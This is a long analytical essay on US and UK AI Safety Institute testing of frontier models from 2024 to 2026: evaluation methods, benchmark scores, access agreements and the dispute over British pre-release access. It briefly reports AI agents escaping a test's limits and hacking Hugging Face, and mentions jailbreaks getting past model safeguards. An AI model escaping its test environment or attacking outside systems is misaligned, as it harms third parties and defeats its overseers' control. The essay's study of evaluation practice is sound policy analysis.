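Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings on 19 November in a short summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December, again in a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Before each release, the testers had access to the model for a limited period and gave the developer their initial findings.

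The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They left out safeguards for o1 because the version they received did not have all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. They tested software and AI development because they reasoned that a model unable to carry out a cyber-attack might still help someone build a model that could.

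In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a Linux command. The software ran the command on an isolated machine, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached a limit on messages or time.

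Before the real test, staff ran the agent on practice tasks, read the results and fixed anything that was holding the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a faulty tool. Otherwise, a low score could have been caused by the testers' software rather than the model's limits.

For many tasks they reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The measure suits hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can try again. It also gives much higher figures than a single attempt would. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

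### Who ran what

According to NIST, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". The trade publication MLex called the tests "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The testers discussed methods and helped interpret each other's findings. But the institutes set different tasks in cyber-attacks and software, the two subjects where both published results on what the models could do.

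**Cyber-attacks.** The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. Each is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of characters. The UK institute used 47 challenges in the same format, 15 from a public competition and 32 private ones written by its staff and outside experts.

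British experts also rated the skill each challenge required, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. Most challenges were rated "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security) or "apprentice" (someone with one to three years in the profession), the two lowest levels above no skill.

To test skill in software and AI development, the US institute used nine tasks from a public benchmark, MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program. In one, it trains a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. Scores run from 0 per cent, for the program the agent starts with, to 100 per cent, for the best known human result. The UK institute used 14 families of tasks, covering general reasoning as well as software, and adapted just over half of them from the research organisation METR. These tasks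 took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours each.

**Biology.** Only the US institute published its results. It gave the models 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, laboratory protocols, gene cloning, and figures and tables from scientific papers. The UK institute gave no reason for withholding its findings on both models, though the sensitivity of the subject may explain it.

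Experts from member agencies of the TRAINS taskforce also helped the US institute. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The clearest thing the institutes had in common was Inspect, a testing platform built by the UK institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, records that the institute had made the code freely available. The Americans adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on Inspect, which made their tests easier for British staff to check or repeat. But since anyone could download Inspect, the Americans could have used it without a memorandum.

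### The scores

The table gives the main results for both models. In November the testers used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview for comparison, though not all three on every test. In December they added the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges (Pass@10) | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
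| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert (Pass@10) | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice (Pass@10) | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (average score) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (single attempt) | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (single attempt) | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet usually scored higher than the older version, but often only slightly. On the British apprentice tasks, it solved five of 14 (36 per cent) and the older version solved four (29 per cent). On the American machine-learning tasks, the testers found no statistically significant improvement.

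The institutes came to different conclusions about o1. On the American challenges it was clearly the best, solving 18 out of 40 when the next best models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any of the others did, plus three that none of them did. On the British tasks it scored lower than the upgraded Sonnet at both skill levels, although the British testers considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

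Both findings may be correct. The three extra challenges that o1 solved were all in cryptography, where the work is largely mathematical, while the British tasks covered a wider range of skills, including navigating networks and operating systems. The American result alone would have suggested that o1 was considerably better at hacking than its rivals, and the British result alone that it was slightly worse. The difference is the best argument for letting the institutes run different tests, as long as someone reads both sets of results.

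No model in either exercise solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team to solve them more than 75 minutes. British staff also gave the upgraded Sonnet hints on three tasks to see how much help it needed. On the hardest of these, it found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with guidance.

In biology, the upgraded Sonnet scored slightly above doctoral-level experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. It scored about the same as they did on reading tables, and well below them on cloning, protocols and figures. With similar software, o1 came close to the experts on sequences. It also matched them on cloning when the testers took its most common answer over 20 attempts, but the cloning set has only 33 questions.

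The US institute then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without the multiple-choice options. Most of the models generally did worse, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from eliminating unlikely answers. However, many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstated the models' ability, while strict marking probably made the open-ended scores too low.

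Both institutes tested safeguards in the upgraded Sonnet and found that determined users could get round them, as other researchers had found with other public AI systems.

### How much the results can bear

The testers wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that either model was safe to release. They acknowledged that they had little time, covered a narrow set of tasks, and spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. An attacker with more money and patience might get more out of the same model.

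The testers had also tuned their November agents specifically for the two versions of Sonnet. This made sense for finding out whether the new model was dangerous, but it may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In December, the early version of o1 was unreliable at calling tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to add ways for it to recover from mistakes. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

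One British result probably reflects this problem. The UK institute's software tasks included a set in which the tools may return false results and the agent has to notice. The older o1-preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on this set, and o1 only 24 per cent. Without the set, o1's average for software engineering would have been about 54 per cent instead of 50, still well behind Sonnet's 66.

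The small number of tasks was another difficulty. For most scores, the testers reported a standard error, which is roughly the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It was 8 percentage points for o1's 45 per cent on Cybench and 7.6 for the runners-up. These figures estimate how much the scores might have changed with a different selection of challenges. They do not cover the effect of building the agent differently, which the December testers acknowledged.

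The technical reports also contain minor errors. The summary of the British cyber results gives o1's success rate on apprentice tasks as 46 per cent, while the detailed results and NIST's own summary give 36. The best comparison model on the American machine-learning tasks in November scored 48 per cent in the summary and 46 in the detailed table. The staff were working quickly, and these errors do not change the broad findings.

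Models have since far surpassed these scores. In 2024 the testers could measure a frontier model's hacking ability with competition puzzles, most of which a beginner might solve. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. A regulator or company today would learn almost nothing about the risk of a new model from the 2024 scores. The methods remain more useful, especially what the testers learned about how easily a score can change.

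### How a method changed a score

The institutes learned most about joint testing from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it in October and November, meeting weekly, and prepared their findings for the first meeting of the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the purpose was to learn how to run a test together, and the testers did not expect to find out anything new about the model.

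For that reason the institutes chose ordinary public benchmarks, two of which were already too easy to show differences between the best models. GSM8K consists of primary-school mathematics word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model will make something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. Only the US institute ran it, and it found that Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

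The mathematics test was the most instructive. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each question and prompted it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent.

To find out why, the teams exchanged their code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings:

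- **The limit on length.** Testers cap how much text a model may produce. If the cap is too low, the software cuts the model off in the middle of its reasoning, and there is no final answer to mark.
- **The parsing of the answer.** A program has to find the final number in a paragraph of working and compare it with the answer key. If it looks in the wrong place, or expects "18" and finds "$18.00", it may mark a correct answer wrong.

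After they fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The model had not changed, but its apparent error rate fell from 10.1 per cent to 3.8, so more than three-fifths of the mistakes in the first run had come from the test. The British score, 94.8, stayed somewhat lower than the other two.

The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on the reading test. The test was scored by F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model gave was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gave). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model gets a high F1 only if it does well on both. The British gave Llama basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporeans added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The Americans gave no examples, but they wrote detailed instructions, spent extra time improving them, and had the model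 reason before answering, and it scored 82.7.

There was no bug to fix this time. Which score is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what someone determined to get the most out of the model would get, which is usually the relevant case for a dangerous ability. But if the two governments had agreed to require extra precautions for any model scoring above 80, this model would have needed them in the US but not in the UK.

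The network suggested that testers report a range of scores from different set-ups, document their choices, and agree on the method before they start. It also considered registering experiments in advance, a practice in medicine and psychology that makes it harder for researchers to choose the method that gives the result they want.

The institutes' own work on Sonnet shows why this matters. They tested the upgraded Sonnet in November, then used it as a comparison model for o1 a month later, and several of its scores were different:

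| Test of the upgraded Sonnet | November | December | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57.3% | 48.6% | Five attempts became ten; new limits on messages and time |
| Cybench challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | No change in the number of attempts or messages |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice (UK) | 36% | 46% | 14 tasks became 13 |

The Cybench difference is a single challenge and is probably chance. The fall of almost nine points on the machine-learning tasks is less likely to be chance, although the standard errors of 6 to 7 points don't rule it out. In November an attempt could last up to ten hours, and most finished within four. In December the testers allowed the model 100 messages instead of 60, but stopped each attempt after two hours of running the tools. The tasks involve training programs, which takes time, so the shorter limit may have hurt the model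 more than the extra messages helped it.

The December average also leaves out one of the nine tasks, house price prediction, although the testers still described the set as having nine. The omission does not explain the fall, because Sonnet's November average would have been 57.8 without that task.

Sonnet and o1 were practically equal when tested in the same month under the same rules, but comparing Sonnet's published score from November with o1's from December would suggest that Sonnet was nine points better at this kind of work. The institutes sensibly reran the older models. However, a government that wanted to follow progress from one model to the next would need either to keep its method fixed or to repeat the old tests every time.

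### The promise in the memorandum

By 20 November 2024, less than eight months after the signing, the two institutes had carried out the joint test promised in the memorandum, using a publicly accessible model.

The Llama exercise fits the agreement's wording best, because anyone could download the model and both institutes ran the same two benchmarks on it and compared the results. Sonnet and o1 were public by the time the institutes published their findings, but not during most of the testing. The institutes therefore did more than they had promised by testing two unreleased models in areas that mattered for national security.

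The institutes came closest to the memorandum's broader aim of a shared approach to testing in the Llama exercise, where they found out why their results differed and agreed on most of what to do about it. The exercise could be seen as a weak way to keep the promise, because it tested no dangerous abilities and its benchmarks were too easy. The institutes also ran it with Singapore as part of a wider network, so the memorandum may not have been the reason for it. However, the published note on the memorandum did not require a difficult test or one limited to the two countries.

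Applying those lessons to secret models and dangerous abilities would have been harder. It would have required giving the same private test to the same model in both countries and explaining any difference. The published 2024 results contain no example of this. The o1 tests followed within weeks of the Llama exercise, so the staff had little time to change their approach.

The US institute helped lead the network's first joint testing exercise but did not appear among the participants in the next two, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (10 February 2025) describes one, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The other, on AI agents, took place in July 2025, as the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)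 records. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the work on agents, including Kenya, France and the European Commission, but not the United States.

### Work with the companies in 2025

The two institutes kept working together with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of the work: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic said the relationship began with consultations and became a continuing partnership in which both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development. It particularly valued governments' knowledge of national security.

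The institutes found security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and did some of the testing before release, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said the US institute's research, done in partnership with the UK institute, had led to concrete improvements in the companies' security.

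In 2024 the testers had mostly measured what a model could do and published the scores, but by 2025 they were looking for faults that the company could fix. The UK AI Security Institute said this work was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The 2025 work was probably more useful to the public than another set of benchmark scores, because the companies made changes as a result.

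The later work is harder for outsiders to judge. Both governments put their names to the 2024 technical reports, which contain tables of tasks, error bars and pages of admitted weaknesses. In September 2025 the institutes instead referred readers to blog posts in which each company described faults in its own product. Readers could learn that the partnership had produced improvements, but they could not compare the two institutes' findings as they could with o1.

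NIST's statement also shows how the official purpose had changed. It ended by committing both institutes to "secure AI innovation", best practices in measurement and standards, and a better understanding of the most advanced models, closely following the wording of the previous week's Technology Prosperity Deal.

### Whose findings the companies credit

Companies usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it, which is a useful check on the institutes' own accounts. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* (2024) reported that both institutes had jointly tested the upgraded Sonnet before release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) noted that both had evaluated a version of o1, but it did not include their results, which the institutes published nearly two weeks later.

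Credit of this sort is little evidence by itself, because a company can truthfully name an evaluator whose results were unflattering or whose access was brief. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, which uses the US institute's 2025 name, lists both institutes and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models, but attributes no findings to any of them.

Joint testing became harder for both institutes in 2026. The US institute stopped publishing assessments in June, so its staff would have had difficulty putting their name to a joint report even if they had done the work. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's testing before release, which ruled out a joint test like the one the institutes had run on the upgraded Sonnet two years earlier. The UK institute could still examine the model later, but eWeek pointed out that this would be too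 late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

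## Who gets access to unreleased models, and who can stop it

Anthropic could leave the UK institute out of its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 because no law required it to share the model. Both institutes depend on developers' consent, but Britain is in the weaker position because nearly all the leading developers are American. Even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. The US government can therefore influence whether British testers get access to a model.

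### From agreement to release

Testing begins with a voluntary agreement between an institute and a developer on what the testers may examine and how they will protect the developer's secrets. NIST has announced its agreements with developers but does not appear to have published the texts.

The developer then supplies the model, usually through an interface that sends the testers' questions to the developer's computers and returns the model's answers. The developer keeps the weights and can end access at any time. It may also be able to read the questions, which is a problem if a test draws on secret knowledge of weapons. The alternative is to put a copy of the model on government machines, which keeps the questions private but gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its 2026 agreements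 support testing in classified environments, but did not say how developers would supply the models.

Testers usually have limited time to run their evaluations. On the US side, specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The institute reports its findings to the developer, which may strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements".

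The developer decides when to release the model, so it also decides how useful the testing can be. If it hands over a model three days before launch, testers may still find a serious fault, but engineers will have little time to fix it.

### When a developer declines

The UK institute can't compel a developer to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it this power would require legislation. The government has shown little interest in legislating. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach is of little help with an unreleased model, which the public isn't using yet. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions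 that October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra emphasised the institute's scientific research, according to the same source.

The question of whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient came up again in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about this in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

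If a developer refuses early access, the institute can test the model as an ordinary customer once it is public. The safeguards would then be switched on, and the findings would come too late to affect the launch. The institute could not do this if the developer offered the model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The institute can also study open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber-attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testers without access to a closed model could therefore learn roughly what it can do by waiting about half a year and testing a comparable open one. That is too late to warn anyone before release, and it works only while developers keep publishing strong open models.

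The US institute has no more power over developers than the British one, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. These controls can stop a company from sending a technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners inside the United States.

In June 2026 the department used them against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a *Financial Times* report, the restrictions covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by American AI companies. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. Late that month Lutnick allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann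 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

The commerce secretary made the decision, and the institute had no such power. Export controls also do not require developers to submit models for testing. But a company that has had its best product blocked once has a strong reason to cooperate with officials' requests.

### The agreements since Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, governments and developers reached an agreement at Bletchley that was the first step from the companies' July promises to testing by governments. The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, did not commit to a date, a particular model or a minimum testing period.

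In April 2024, when Raimondo and Donelan signed their memorandum, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the UK institute access to a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Two months later, the UK institute had pre-release access to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The agreements that followed were between one government and one developer at a time:

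| Date | Developer | Government side | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | US institute | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | UK government | AI in public services, with a role for the UK institute |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | UK government | Investment and public services; more sharing of technical information with the UK institute |
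| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK institute | Research on safety and security |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US institute | Evaluation before and after release; research |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | UK institute | Research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the effects of chatbots on users |

The American agreements are mainly about access to models, while the published British ones are mostly about research and the use of AI in government. The UK institute still had access in practice. In May 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of the few laboratories in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has mentioned "long-standing arrangements" for testing, but outsiders can't tell whether these oblige developers to do anything.

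ITPro reported in *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that Microsoft, Google and xAI had all agreed to give their models to both institutes in May 2026, but it described British terms only for Microsoft. Microsoft's British agreement covers ways of evaluating dangerous abilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

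NIST announced on 5 May that it had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified them as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST now listed a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes. This suggests that officials wanted to know how far ahead American models were as well as how dangerous they were. NIST did not mention the UK institute, which it had named as a partner when it announced the 2024 agreements.

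Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it wrote that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. At Bletchley, Meta had accepted government testing, but it was not among the five companies.

Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found an error message at the link on 11 May, and the link later redirected to the US institute's own site, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. A later report, based on unnamed sources, said White House officials had ordered it. The deletion did not by itself cancel the agreements, but their texts were unpublished, so the announcement was the public's main evidence of what the companies had agreed to.

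### Claude Mythos 5.1

The British testers had timely access to the earlier Mythos models. Anthropic announced the first in April 2026. About a week later, ministers told companies in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the UK institute had already tested it and found it substantially more capable at cyber-attacks than earlier models. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

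That August, according to Minval Politika, the *Financial Times* reported that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing this access.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards, and offered it only to approved organisations in the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first Anthropic model that the UK institute could not test before release. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

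De Zoete argued that Anthropic had not singled out the institute. But the institute had been one of the few outsiders allowed to see such models early, so being treated like every other foreign organisation was a loss.

Anthropic has not publicly given a reason for the exclusion. Its announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible", which suggests that Washington had some influence but not that it ordered the exclusion. A British government source told the *Financial Times* that some British officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the administration's request, but the newspaper could not confirm this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented such a request as the cause, which goes beyond the evidence.

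During the same period, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. When journalists asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office cited this test as proof that the system still worked. The test does show that there was no complete ban on British testing in early September, but also that which models the institute saw depended on the company.

### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

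On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who had told the US institute in June to stop publishing its assessments.

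Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

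That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British testing of Astra, unless American officials had finished reviewing the model before OpenAI gave it to the UK institute. Or the official may have been describing a new practice as if it were already established.

A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing its handling of Mythos 5.1.

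The British government did not confirm or deny the request. On the record, it said only that the institute "continues to work closely with the US government", other countries and the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the likely effect, but the news was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met Trump in New York two days before Politico's report and had spent that week presenting the UK institute as a leader in international AI safety.

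Politico reported that the companies were "asked", while later reports described an instruction or a ban. The difference matters because companies are normally free to refuse a request, and nobody has published an order. But by September the same government had already blocked two of Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. Even if refusing was lawful, it could harm a company's business when the government is both its customer and its regulator.

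### The case for an American review first

The security argument is serious, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Britain. In their April letter, British ministers warned that new models could find software weaknesses and write the code to exploit them much faster than before. If a model can do this, officials have good reason to want their own systems checked and repaired before more people can use the model. Security researchers similarly tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before telling anyone else.

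Sharing a model also creates risks, even if every tester is trustworthy, because each additional user has passwords that someone could steal and testers often receive versions with fewer safeguards. This is a reason to limit the number of early users. The US government would bear much of the blame if an American model it had allowed abroad were used in an attack. A British government with the same companies on its territory might well ask for access first too.

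But the argument supports a short delay better than a long one. Trump's June order would let the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the government takes all 30 days and the company plans to release the model on day 30, the UK institute loses the chance to test it beforehand, although nobody has refused it access. To preserve that chance, the two reviews would have to overlap or the company would have to postpone the release.

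Delay also harms American security. The two institutes' work in 2025 led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix weaknesses in their systems, and a second team may find faults that the first missed. The UK institute is a government team from a close intelligence ally, and it never holds the weights if it works through an interface. Sharing a model with it is much less risky than releasing the model generally, and probably much less risky than giving many private companies access.

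The policy also depends on the US having enough testers to do the review quickly. In 2026 the US institute had little money and went through several directors in quick succession. The case for putting American testers first would be stronger if the US government had funded them properly.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision after lobbying by Narayan. Developers could again give models to the UK institute before release without running into trouble with Washington. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

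Narayan became the first named official to confirm this publicly, in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives to talk. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access, and ministers had never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

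Narayan also said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence of the reversal, because Google had announced Argon almost two weeks earlier and press reports of the White House request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg quoted him as saying the institute now had Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access had returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The White House may have made its request earlier, and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without the British testers 40 days before the *Telegraph*'s story.

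When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Neither government appears to have published any terms, so the arrangement may be only an understanding between officials.

### What the memorandum could have done

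British ministers could not cite a published term of the 2024 memorandum that the White House had broken. The governments had promised to share information between the institutes, but the White House had made its request to private companies about their own models. Narayan therefore had to negotiate the matter as a political favour while Britain was also trying to settle its trade disputes with Washington.

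If the memorandum had promised that neither government would obstruct the other's testing, the September request would clearly have broken that promise, and American officials might have hesitated or at least told London first. But the memorandum was almost certainly not binding, so the White House could still have made the request. And if Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for reasons of its own, even a binding treaty would have made no difference unless one of the governments had also passed a law compelling the company to provide access.

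A British law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would strengthen the UK institute's position with the companies. It would help less if the US government prohibited the export of a model, because the developer could not obey both governments and would probably not sell the model in Britain.

The British government has also tried to become less dependent on American technology. In June ministers put its spending on "sovereign" AI at £1.6 billion, with £500 million going directly to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to a plan for hardware. This is much less than the American companies spend, and it is unlikely to produce a rival to their best models soon.

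Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help British firms that test AI systems, for instance by setting requirements for those that work on critical infrastructure, and to lead research on how to verify what AI systems and agents do. This would give it useful work if access were interrupted again, though its advice on the most dangerous models would still be less valuable without seeing them.

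The British approach was still voluntary at the start of December 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street said Burnham wanted international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis and planned to speak to Altman. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the UK institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

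## How to tell copying from a parallel response

By November 2023 the US and UK governments had announced AI Safety Institutes six days apart. The institutes had the same name apart from the country, and neither could compel a company to do anything. Governments often adopt similar policies for reasons other than copying, so these similarities do not prove that the US copied the UK, though that is the obvious explanation. Political scientists have developed ways to work out which reason applies.

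### How two governments come to have the same policy

Policy diffusion is the influence of one government's choice on another's. In *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) take as their null hypothesis that governments decide independently, so anyone who claims diffusion has to show that a country's own circumstances cannot explain what it did and when. They describe four ways one government can influence another: emulation, learning, competition and coercion.

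Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, without judging how well it works. Many poor countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, for example, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in rich ones. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a study of why organisations of all kinds grow alike, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) called this sort of copying "mimetic" and linked it to unclear goals and poorly understood technology. AI testing in 2023 had both, since there was no agreed method for testing a frontier model. These conditions make copying more plausible in advance, but they are not evidence that anyone copied.

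DiMaggio and Powell also described a "normative" process, in which members of one profession carry the same ideas into different organisations. Two governments that consult the same few specialists may build similar bodies even if neither has looked at the other's.

Learning requires results, because officials adopt a policy after seeing that it has worked abroad and becoming more confident in it. Learning can be selective. In the same set of articles, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and largely discounted evidence that it did harm. In October 2023 the British institute had no results for others to learn from, though its parent taskforce had a few months' experience of hiring scientists and dealing with developers. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning becomes more like emulation when officials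 pay attention only to countries like their own.

In competition, a government acts because another's move could make it lose something, usually investment or exports. Duane Swank argued that this was why other countries with economies like America's followed its 1986 reform of company taxes. An institute that only tests models is unlikely to shift much investment. But governments also compete for prestige, which they can easily gain or lose at a summit.

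Coercion is pressure from a stronger party, such as a lender that attaches conditions to a loan. To show that it happened, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted the policy, and trace how they influenced the decision. Britain had no comparable power over the United States, so coercion is not a plausible explanation.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found all four processes in the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and came under pressure from state governments. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Shipan and Volden could separate the four because they had 25 years of decisions from hundreds of cities to compare.

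Governments can also adopt similar policies without diffusion, either because a common shock prompts several of them to act at once or because they coordinate. In *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005), Elkins and Simmons reserve the word "diffusion" for governments that influence one another without coordinating, so a policy that two governments plan together doesn't count.

Governments can respond to a shared shock and copy one another at the same time. In March 2020 governments across Europe closed their schools within a few weeks of one another. They faced the same virus, but ministers also watched their neighbours and found it harder to keep schools open once those neighbours had closed theirs.

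### Galton's problem

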